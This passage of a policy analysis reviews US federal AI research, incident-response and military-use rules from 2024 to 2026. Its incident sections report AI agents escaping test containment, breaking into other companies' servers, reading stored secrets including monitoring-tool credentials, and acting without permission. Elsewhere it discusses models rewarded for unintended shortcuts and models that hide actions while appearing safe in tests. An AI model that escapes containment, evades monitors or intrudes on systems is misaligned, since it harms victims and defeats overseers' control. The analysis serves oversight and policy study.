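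Section 3.3(h) required only one public product, unclassified guidance on security weaknesses in AI, which four agencies had to publish where appropriate. It is hard to identify any research project that exists because of the section. Both duties ended with the memorandum in June 2026.

### The Action Plan's three recommendations

In the Action Plan's section "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the White House argued that poorly understood models are hard to rely on where "lives are at stake", and that breakthroughs would let the government use AI more fully in national security.

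This is a good reason for the military to pay for the research, since a commander has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing how it will perform in combat. But it concerns only the people who use AI. Someone whose bank or hospital is disrupted by someone else's AI agent has just as much interest in the research, and the section does not mention that kind of harm.

The first recommendation was for DARPA, working with CAISI and NSF, to lead a technology programme to advance interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working properly when someone deliberately attacks it, for example by planting misleading material in its training data.

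The second was to make the same three subjects a priority in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. Another part of the Action Plan made OSTP responsible for the strategic plan.

The third was a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners were to coordinate it, so, like the research in NSM-25, it had no lead agency.

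### What officials mean by "control"

The word "control" appears in all of these assignments, but its meaning changes.

| Text | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, 2024 | "AI systems and controls" | Not defined; probably the safeguards around an AI system |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "AI control systems" | Not defined; probably technology for keeping AI under its operators' direction |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "Use control" | Not defined; probably preventing unauthorised use |
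| DARPA's report, June 2026 | "AI control" | Techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent" |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Controllability" | Being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "Steerability" | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives |

In NSM-25, the phrase comes just before a passage on cybersecurity weaknesses. Security specialists use "controls" for protective measures such as passwords and access limits, so the research was probably meant to make these harder to defeat. By 2025 the subject had become control over the AI itself, but the wording was still ambiguous because engineers also use "control system" for the equipment that runs a power station or factory.

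DARPA defines AI control for its own programme as covering the specification of a system's goals, preventing unintended behaviour, correcting the system quickly and keeping human oversight effective as AI improves. Many AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for methods that limit the harm a system can do even if it is working against its operators. DARPA's definition includes that problem but also covers building systems that do not work against their operators.

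In NSPM-11, the White House distinguishes between controllability and steerability. For example, if an AI agent that manages military supplies starts sending fuel to the wrong base, it is controllable if officers can notice this and stop it, and steerable if engineers can change it to follow the intended priorities. An agency most needs to be able to notice and stop such errors when steering has failed.

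Neither term requires anyone to understand why the agent went wrong, and the word "interpretability" does not appear in NSPM-11. An agency could concentrate on monitoring and shutdown and still follow the memorandum. That may be the quickest way to make today's systems safer to use, but it works less well for a system that behaves well only while its operators are watching, because they would see nothing to correct.

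All three 2026 definitions also concern whether a system serves its operators. A perfectly steerable model would help a careless or malicious operator as readily as a responsible one. The research list in NSM-25 included risks to civil liberties, which control alone does not address. In NSPM-11, Trump partly addressed these risks by telling agencies to pursue the research "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections".

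### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched the recommended programme, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026, just over ten months after the Action Plan came out, with CAISI as a close partner. The programme's report quotes the plan's recommendation, and the report's drafters spoke to the plan's authors, so there is little doubt that the plan prompted the work.

At a preparatory workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems that most needed research. The June report sets out 15 of them, five each for interpretability, control and robustness, and DARPA plans to update the list every six months.

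DARPA argues that these problems are underfunded because solving them brings companies no immediate profit. This is convincing for specifically military needs, such as preventing an agent from carrying information between networks with different classification levels, but less so for interpretability in general, which several leading developers already study. DARPA responds that AI Forge will complement the companies' work with longer-term research.

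The funding is modest. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of up to a year costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The programme later capped first-round project budgets at $1.5 million, excluding computing. Ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million, whereas the administration pledged $5 billion in July 2026 for the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same month, the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

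Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the awards, and a Governing Council chooses the winners. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists the rules for applicants in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit only one proposal per round. Winners should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would let any developer use them.

The project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, although other foreign researchers can take part with approval. The rule is understandable for research tied to defence, but it shrinks the pool of possible leaders in a field that recruits worldwide. In NSM-25, Biden had called bringing highly skilled foreign AI experts to the United States a national security priority.

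The programme's sponsors include the armed services, Cyber Command and parts of the intelligence community, but not the Energy Department or Homeland Security. Only universities can apply for the money. This fits the programme's purpose but excludes the Energy Department's national laboratories, including those whose scientists have tested models for nuclear risk.

Many universities responded to DARPA's request for information, and the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 replies. The first funding round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At about that time, the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

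By late November the site listed nine research problems for a second round but still no awards from the first. Applicants have to pitch their ideas in person or online and then negotiate contracts, so the delay is not alarming. But 16 months after the Action Plan, there is no public evidence that the programme has paid for any research.

The second round has a fourth subject, "AI Assurance", on justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* also lists a new problem under the subject of control, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". That could include AI systems that do AI research, a capability no agency has a public duty to test for.

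AI Forge is also NSF's clearest contribution to this part of the Action Plan. NSF announced the programme jointly with DARPA but did not state its own share of the cost. It has published much larger sums for other AI work. The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), reports that NSF is investing $380 million in a network of automated laboratories and that the National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams. Some of those teams may study interpretability, but the total does not show how many.

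DARPA's separate CLARA programme aims to combine predictive AI with rule-based reasoning, with proposals due by April 17, 2026 (*DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). CLARA could make some systems more reliable, but DARPA presents AI Forge, not CLARA, as its response to the Action Plan.

### The missing research plan and hackathon

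The new strategic plan for AI research appears not to have been published by early December 2026. Officials began work on it before the Action Plan, aiming to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 plan and map out federal research for the next three to five years. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, gives the public comment period as April 29 to May 29, 2025. Comments closed eight weeks before the White House announced that interpretability, control and robustness would be priorities.

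In August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, presumably this one. Her article was about a different document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which a separate law required OSTP to submit. The strategy gives guidance on organising federally funded research for national security and includes AI and autonomy among its 15 critical technology areas.

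The White House also sends agencies yearly research priorities for their budgets. In September 2025 it put AI and quantum computing first for fiscal year 2027, as Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported. Agencies therefore have some direction without the strategic plan. But putting AI first does not determine how much funding should go to understanding and controlling AI systems rather than making them more capable.

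That choice is difficult because the Action Plan calls for the strategic plan to prioritise both. When the Action Plan was published, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified the two priorities as research to advance AI's abilities and "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. The strategic plan could rank the two or divide money between them. Until OSTP publishes it, outsiders cannot tell how seriously the administration takes the second priority.

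There is no clear public sign of the hackathon either. The Wilson Center's audit does not mention it, and AI Forge's public materials do not describe one. CLARA's competitive hackathons are for teams within that programme. Agencies may have held a small or classified event, as the audit found that the public could not verify progress on 33 of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. But an open contest for the best academics would have needed some publicity, so the hackathon probably has not taken place.

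### A duty for every agency

Trump signed NSPM-11 four days after the launch of AI Forge. Section 5(d) requires agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also develop skills and good practice in this field, if Congress provides the money.

The assignment in NSPM-11 looks much like the one in NSM-25. It uses "shall" and "prioritize", names no lead, sets no deadline and does not require agencies to report what they have done. The main improvement is that NSPM-11 defines the four qualities, so agencies at least know what kind of technology to work on. NSM-25 listed many research subjects and made all of them optional.

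NSPM-11 also leaves unclear how many agencies have the duty. It uses "agencies" as shorthand for executive departments and agencies, which would include Commerce and NSF. But Trump did not address the memorandum to either, although they are two of the three partners in AI Forge. DARPA is covered more clearly because it belongs to the Defense Department, whose secretary is an addressee.

AI Forge fits section 5(d) well but cannot have resulted from it, because DARPA and NSF announced the programme first. In October, DARPA's web page still connected AI Forge to the Action Plan. No public programme can be clearly traced to section 5(d), but an agency could meet the duty by changing the priorities of its classified research.

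### Is the Action Plan stronger on research?

The Action Plan is arguably stronger than NSM-25 on interpretability and control, though not on most other subjects. It asked for a specific programme and named DARPA to lead it. If DARPA had done nothing, Congress could have asked its director why. Under NSM-25, eight agency heads could each have pointed to some safety research and reasonably claimed to have complied.

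The results so far support the claim. A recommendation with no deadline led to a public programme with two named partners, while an order to eight agencies had no obvious result. This evidence is limited, because the Action Plan came from the administration that had to carry it out and NSM-25 came from its predecessor. Agencies might have pursued NSM-25's vague order more energetically under Biden. But the vague wording is itself a weakness, because it makes the order easier for a new administration to neglect.

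One drawback of choosing DARPA is that AI Forge studies problems that matter to the military and intelligence agencies. Its three original subjects leave out several from the list in NSM-25, including privacy technology and the labelling of synthetic media. Many methods for understanding a model should be useful to civilians too, but a university team that wants to study how a chatbot affects ordinary users would have trouble fitting its proposal to the programme.

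The Action Plan's advantage is also limited to getting research started. The Wilson Center found that implementation was strongest for recommendations a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker for those that needed money or lasting cooperation. AI Forge has issued its documents, but its success depends on whether the projects produce methods that work on the newest models and whether developers adopt them.

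Suppose an AI Forge team discovers that a widely used commercial model behaves safely in tests but hides some of its actions from users. The team would demonstrate its results to the Governing Council and could publish them. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) would probably hear about the finding because it is a sponsor. The developer might too, since AI companies are meant to take part in the forum. But neither the Action Plan nor NSPM-11 assigns anyone to confirm the finding, warn the developer or check that it fixes the model.

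Section 3.3(h) of NSM-25 did not do so either, but AISI's role in warning developers about dangerous models came closer. It was still an imperfect fit, because an agency would first have had to make a university's discovery its own finding, and the warnings concerned abilities that someone could misuse, not hidden behaviour. Trump ended that role the same week AI Forge began. If a developer ignored the team's discovery today, no official would have failed in any public duty.

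## Responding when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system causes harm, someone has to warn others who may be at risk, contain the damage and find out what went wrong. NSM-25 and the Action Plan assign agencies parts of the first two jobs, but neither makes any agency responsible for investigating. In summer 2026, AI agents being tested by several leading developers broke into other organisations' computers. That October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents.

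### What the two documents assigned

The public text of NSM-25 contains no plan for responding to an incident. The closest provision required AISI to warn developers about models that could be dangerous, but it did not cover harm that had already occurred. A developer whose model had caused harm did not have to tell the government or the victims. CISA was to help operators of critical infrastructure apply AISI's safety guidance, which might prevent some incidents but would help little during one.

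The Action Plan has a section on incident response. As Cybersecurity Dive reported when the plan came out, the White House recommended there and elsewhere in the plan:

- an information sharing and analysis centre for AI threats (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would create and run
- changes to CISA's incident response playbooks to cover AI
- work by CAISI with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams
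- guidance from Homeland Security to companies on fixing weaknesses in AI systems and countering attackers who use AI.

The AI-ISAC would mainly pass on warnings. Existing centres each serve one industry, such as banking, whose members tell each other about attacks they have seen. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this one would be the first not tied to a specific sector. That suits AI, because a hospital and a bank may use the same model and share its weaknesses. The playbooks, which are standard procedures for federal agencies after a cyber incident, are more about containing harm.

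Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed these recommendations. Joe O'Brien compared the AI-ISAC to part of a "nervous system" for detecting AI threats. Christopher Covino called the incident response actions "a strong start" but thought the plan lacked a way to coordinate agencies when an incident hits several parts of the economy at once. He suggested a standing model for an AI coordination group, like the one the government uses for major cyberattacks. His criticism is fair, since the plan improves several agencies' tools without putting any of them in charge of a crisis.

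In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, by July 2, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director as advisers (Executive Order 14409, section 2(d)). AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes. If an AI agent broke in through an unknown flaw, the clearinghouse could warn others, but it deals only with the flaw, not the agent.

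The table shows what had become of each assignment by early December 2026.

| Assignment | Lead | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | Unconfirmed |
| Revised response playbooks | CISA | Unconfirmed |
| Standards for response teams | CAISI, now CAISSI | Partly done, through the October 2026 practices |
| Guidance to companies on AI threats | Homeland Security | Partly done, through CISA's share in those practices and its alert of November 30 |
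| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | Due July 2, 2026; unconfirmed |

The government issues warnings about AI threats whether or not the AI-ISAC exists. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA published an alert on November 30 about criminals and other attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, and that the FBI promoted its own six-step guidance the next day. CISA found that the agents let attackers hit more targets, faster, with the same methods. These warnings concern people who misuse AI, not agents that break in unprompted.

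NIST also hosts slides on AI incident response from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the intelligence agencies. The slides describe a 60-minute exercise in which participants role-play decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. They are useful for training but don't set a standard for response teams.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model in a separate incident, after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios,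 2026) covered both incidents.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the fullest account, OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the research model carried out most of the activity. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. They ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account on another service, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

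Other developers soon disclosed their own incidents. The table gives the date by which each incident was public, which may be well after it happened.

| Developer | Public by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 20 | An unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub |
| OpenAI | July 21 | Two models broke into Hugging Face and reached other companies' systems |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Models broke into real systems during testing before release |
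| Meta | August 8 | A model broke into an outside firm's systems during security testing |
| OpenAI | September 25 | Models may have targeted government websites |
| Google | October 16 | A Gemini model broke into three companies |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*, reports the possible targeting of government websites. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally. The list is probably far from complete. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but such a wide range suggests that the companies were not watching closely enough to count them.

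### How officials responded

The first federal response was to monitor the incident, as *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The FBI often declines to discuss open cases, so its silence does not show whether it was investigating.

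Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August 5 the White House was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers were calling its strategy "ad-hoc". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September and the ten practices in October. All of these efforts relied on the companies' cooperation.

State officials used stronger powers. In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can make a company hand over material it would prefer not to publish, so it is a better investigative tool than monitoring or private talks.

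Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from OpenAI. The company disclosed in its report that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff on duty had decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting results by unintended means, which can reinforce that behavior. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

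OpenAI's account is fairly candid and includes admissions against its own interest, but the company chose what to examine and what to leave out. In air accidents, by contrast, an independent federal board investigates, so the airline does not decide which of its own mistakes matter. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh 2026), from the Brennan Center, calls for Congress to examine the systemic failures to inform regulation. Johnson cites reporting on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

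### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's October 2026 document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST contributed through CAISSI. The document uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking would not in itself be a control incident. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving money or operating machinery without authority. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable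 risk of one.

An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The NSA (2026) made this less clear in its press release four days later by describing control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts". A developer that read only the press release might not treat an escape that stayed inside its own network as an incident, although such an escape is the best warning it is likely to get.

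The practices follow the course of an incident.

| Stage | Practices | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Containing harm |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. check and secure the monitors | Containing harm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. limit and shut down the activity | Finding out what went wrong; containing harm |
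| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Containing harm |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify the government; 10. share information publicly | Warning others |

Under practice 1, a developer gives an agent only the access it needs, states clearly what it may and may not do, and builds a way to stop it quickly. The agencies advise developers to design security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. They treat attempts to get around the rules as normal behaviour for a capable agent.

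Under practice 2, a developer sets criteria for how serious an incident is, runs drills, gives outsiders a way to report incidents, and works with independent auditors. The criteria are a weak point because the agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work, so each company decides for now what counts as serious. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether to report the same incident.

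Practices 3 and 4 concern monitoring. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. The agencies warn against relying on AI systems alone and want developers to test their safeguards with both people and AI before using them. In OpenAI's case, the secrets the agents read included credentials for the company's monitoring tool, which is a good argument for practice 4.

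Practices 5 to 7 cover the period after someone notices a problem. They list evidence before shutdown, but a developer would presumably do both at once, since the agent could still be attacking a company during the investigation. Johnson reports that the agencies also call for policies on when to take a model or a test offline, and for senior executives to decide whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. Those executives would then make the decision instead of on-duty staff like those who let OpenAI's test continue in June.

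The last three practices, which are about warning others, fill the largest gap in the 2024 and 2025 documents. For the first time, federal agencies have advised developers in general to tell victims and the government when an agent gets out of control, though developers don't have to follow the advice.

Some critics also think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intrusion through a network, but METR's staff know more about why a model might attempt one. In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices are certainly not written for victims, who benefit mainly if a developer discovers that its agent has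 attacked them and then follows practice 8.

### Who has to report an incident

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it depends on a rule that CISA has yet to finish. The rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA had already missed the deadline in the statute, and it then missed its September target. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the rule was awaiting White House review and that CISA had meanwhile added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing form.

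Even a finished rule would not fully cover AI incidents. If a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report the break-in, but the developer apparently would not unless it also counted as critical infrastructure and the incident affected its own systems. Yet the developer may be the only one that knows an AI agent was responsible and which other organisations the agent reached.

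### The Hugging Face breach under each text

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it had replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists, told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. CyberScoop reported that Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. The company had also tried to reconstruct parts of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work.

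Trump had rescinded NSM-25 about six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. If it had still applied, the FBI or another agency might have traced the attack to OpenAI and concluded that someone could use the model to do serious harm. The agency would then have told OpenAI through AISI's successor. This process would still have fit the case poorly, because nobody had used the model to attack Hugging Face. The memorandum also didn't provide for an official to warn Hugging Face, the Modal Labs customer or anyone else the agents might affect.

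Under the Action Plan, OpenAI or Hugging Face could have reported the attack to the AI-ISAC, if it existed, and the centre could have warned operators of critical infrastructure. Other AI companies might not have received the warning, although they were the most likely to be running similar agents. CAISI's work on response teams might have helped more directly, because a team with a model that would not refuse forensic work could have saved Hugging Face some time.

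The October practices would have made the most difference, probably before the break-in. In late May, OpenAI's team saw agents using the internet without permission, which was at least a near-miss under the agencies' definition and arguably a control incident. A developer following the practices would have scored the event's severity, strengthened containment before letting the agents continue, and considered telling the government. After the break-in, OpenAI would have told Hugging Face, the other affected companies, the government and the public.

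| Text | Who would have told whom | Duty to tell |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, 2024 | AISI would have told OpenAI, if an agency found the model dangerous | On AISI only |
| Action Plan, 2025 | OpenAI or Hugging Face could have told the AI-ISAC, which could have told infrastructure operators | None |
| October 2026 practices | OpenAI would have told the affected companies, the government and the public | None |
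| CIRCIA rule, unfinished | Hugging Face would have told CISA within 72 hours, if it counted as critical infrastructure | On Hugging Face, if covered |

State laws and the companies' contracts may have required more. OpenAI did disclose the incident publicly and work with Hugging Face on the investigation, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation. But the warning signs of late May and June stayed inside the company until August, and none of the four texts would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about those signs.

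## Rules for the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI

Responsibility is simpler when the government itself uses AI than when a company's new model needs testing, a job several agencies could reasonably claim. The agency that uses a system also answers for its risks. In section 4.2 of NSM-25, Biden told the heads of agencies with a national security mission to "monitor, assess, and mitigate risks" tied directly to their own use of AI. In NSPM-11, Trump likewise made commanders and agency heads accountable.

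The weakness of this arrangement is that an official who wants a system quickly also decides whether it is safe enough. Biden tried to correct for that by banning some uses and requiring independent reviews and reports to the White House. Trump rescinded those rules in June 2026 and ordered new ones by the autumn.

### The 2024 framework

The Biden White House set out its detailed rules in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion to NSM-25. The framework covered AI in national security systems, the computers that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work. Separate guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covered other government uses.

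The framework regulated uses, not models. An intelligence agency could let its staff summarise foreign newspapers with a chatbot, but it needed extra safeguards before the same chatbot could help decide who was a suspected terrorist. Some uses were banned outright. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
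- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- estimate casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the system and trained staff took responsibility for the estimates.

The nuclear rule allowed some uses of AI in nuclear command. A model could help analyse radar data on incoming missiles, as long as it did not replace the people whose work was critical to informing the president. Because of the word "solely", the tracking rule did not prohibit tracking someone partly for their speech and partly for another reason.

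The framework allowed agencies to pursue other uses, which it called "high-impact", with safeguards. These included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action. They also included malicious software that spreads by itself, or that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risks unintended behaviour. The rule on such software is the closest the framework came to addressing loss of control.

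From April 22, 2025, an agency that wanted to use high-impact AI first had to assess the benefits and risks in writing, check the quality of the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. The agency had to train operators, guard against their relying too much on the system, and keep monitoring it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

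Each agency needed a chief AI officer and a governance board by December 23, 2024, one of the few deadlines that fell before Biden left office. Every year, the agency had to send the national security adviser a list of its high-impact uses. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system for up to a year at a time, for example if the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations, but had to report the waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The framework provided no waiver for the banned uses.

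Outsiders would not have seen the lists, but departments had to publish the number of waivers each year, so outsiders could have seen whether exceptions were becoming routine. Departments also had to write their own guidance by April 22, 2025, and publish it where feasible.

### Assurance in the Action Plan

The July 2025 Action Plan recommended work on assurance, meaning evidence that a system does what its users need and is secure. It called for the Defense Department to set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of what it would require. It also recommended that the department refine its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, with help from NIST and CAISI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was to publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI.

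These recommendations have clear leads but no dates. They also gave CAISI a small part in the government's own use of AI, an area from which Biden had excluded its predecessor. Better testing would help agencies avoid systems that do not work, but it would not help them decide which uses to avoid. For example, a tool for identifying protesters could pass every assurance test. This limitation mattered less until June 2026, because the framework's bans were still formally in force.

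### NSPM-11's four pillars

When Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", he almost certainly rescinded the framework too, because NSM-25 had called for it. The White House replaced it with four policies, which it called pillars.

- **Adoption:** agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source technology from diverse suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
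- **Assurance:** the systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously.
- **Accountability:** they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

The memorandum defines the four qualities under assurance. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. Controllability and steerability are about correcting a system and shaping its behaviour. A model that sorts satellite images is not robust if it starts labelling farm vehicles as missile launchers after heavy snow, but it is still controllable if analysts can notice the errors and stop relying on it.

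The table compares the new memorandum with the 2024 framework.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | A human must stay in the loop | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Bias | No unlawful discrimination; agencies must look for harmful bias | No "ideological bias" |
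| Casualty estimates | Only with tested systems and responsible, trained staff | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Listed steps before high-impact uses | "Rigorous" testing, with standard methods to follow |
| Yearly list of risky uses | Required | Left to a later policy |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard | Let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop |

The wording on surveillance adds little, because it covers only surveillance that was already illegal. The public text of NSPM-11 omits the rule against AI making nuclear decisions. This omission alone does not permit AI to make them, since other law or nuclear policy may still forbid it.

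Trump left much of the detail to a governance policy, which OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to issue by September 3. The policy should follow M-25-21, OMB's 2025 guidance for civilian agencies, where appropriate. That guidance has its own high-impact category, with minimum safeguards and waivers, so the new policy could restore much of the 2024 procedure. The guidance is less useful as a model for the bans, because it was not written for decisions about nuclear weapons or air strikes.

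### Why suppliers may not hold an off switch

The assurance pillar requires that no supplier be able to disable, block, degrade or modify the military's AI without the government's approval. Agencies can enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means". Because the rule concerns a supplier's ability to do these things, a promise not to switch off a model may be insufficient if the company runs it on its own servers, and agencies may need copies on computers they control.

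The dispute with Anthropic over military use probably explains much of this clause, although the White House did not name any company in it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department on January 9 to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

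By then the military relied on Claude for important work. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the model helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. Officials had good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw such a system during a war.

The clause only partly fits the dispute, which was about contract terms rather than a threat to switch anything off. It is still relevant because a company that can cut off access can enforce its terms. Under NSPM-11, a company can still refuse to sell its model, but once forces depend on the model, the company should have no independent way to withdraw it. The clause is less clear about safeguards trained into a model before delivery, because a company whose model refuses some requests from the start has not kept any power to disable it later. An unapproved update that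 added new refusals would be a much clearer breach.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can do so for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days.

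The memorandum does not define "pattern of conduct." Refusing a contract term once would probably not count as repeated conduct, but refusing the same term from several agencies might. The threat may persuade suppliers to accept uses they would otherwise resist.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The 2024 framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy that dates from 2012. The latest publicly known version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing.

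The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. "Appropriate levels" of judgement therefore need not mean that a person approves every shot. For example, a ship's missile defences may have to fire faster than anyone could react, so the crew exercises its judgement when it decides to turn them on.

The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons. A chatbot that suggests targets to an officer would usually fall outside it, although its advice could lead to a strike. That use would very likely have counted as high-impact under the 2024 framework. Since June 2026, such a use has had to meet the general standards in NSPM-11 and any rules of the agency's own.

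Trump ordered Secretary of War Hegseth to update the directive by September 3, 2026 and review it every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks of a quick revision. Gallego was concerned about changes that might speed up deployment, shorten testing, or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

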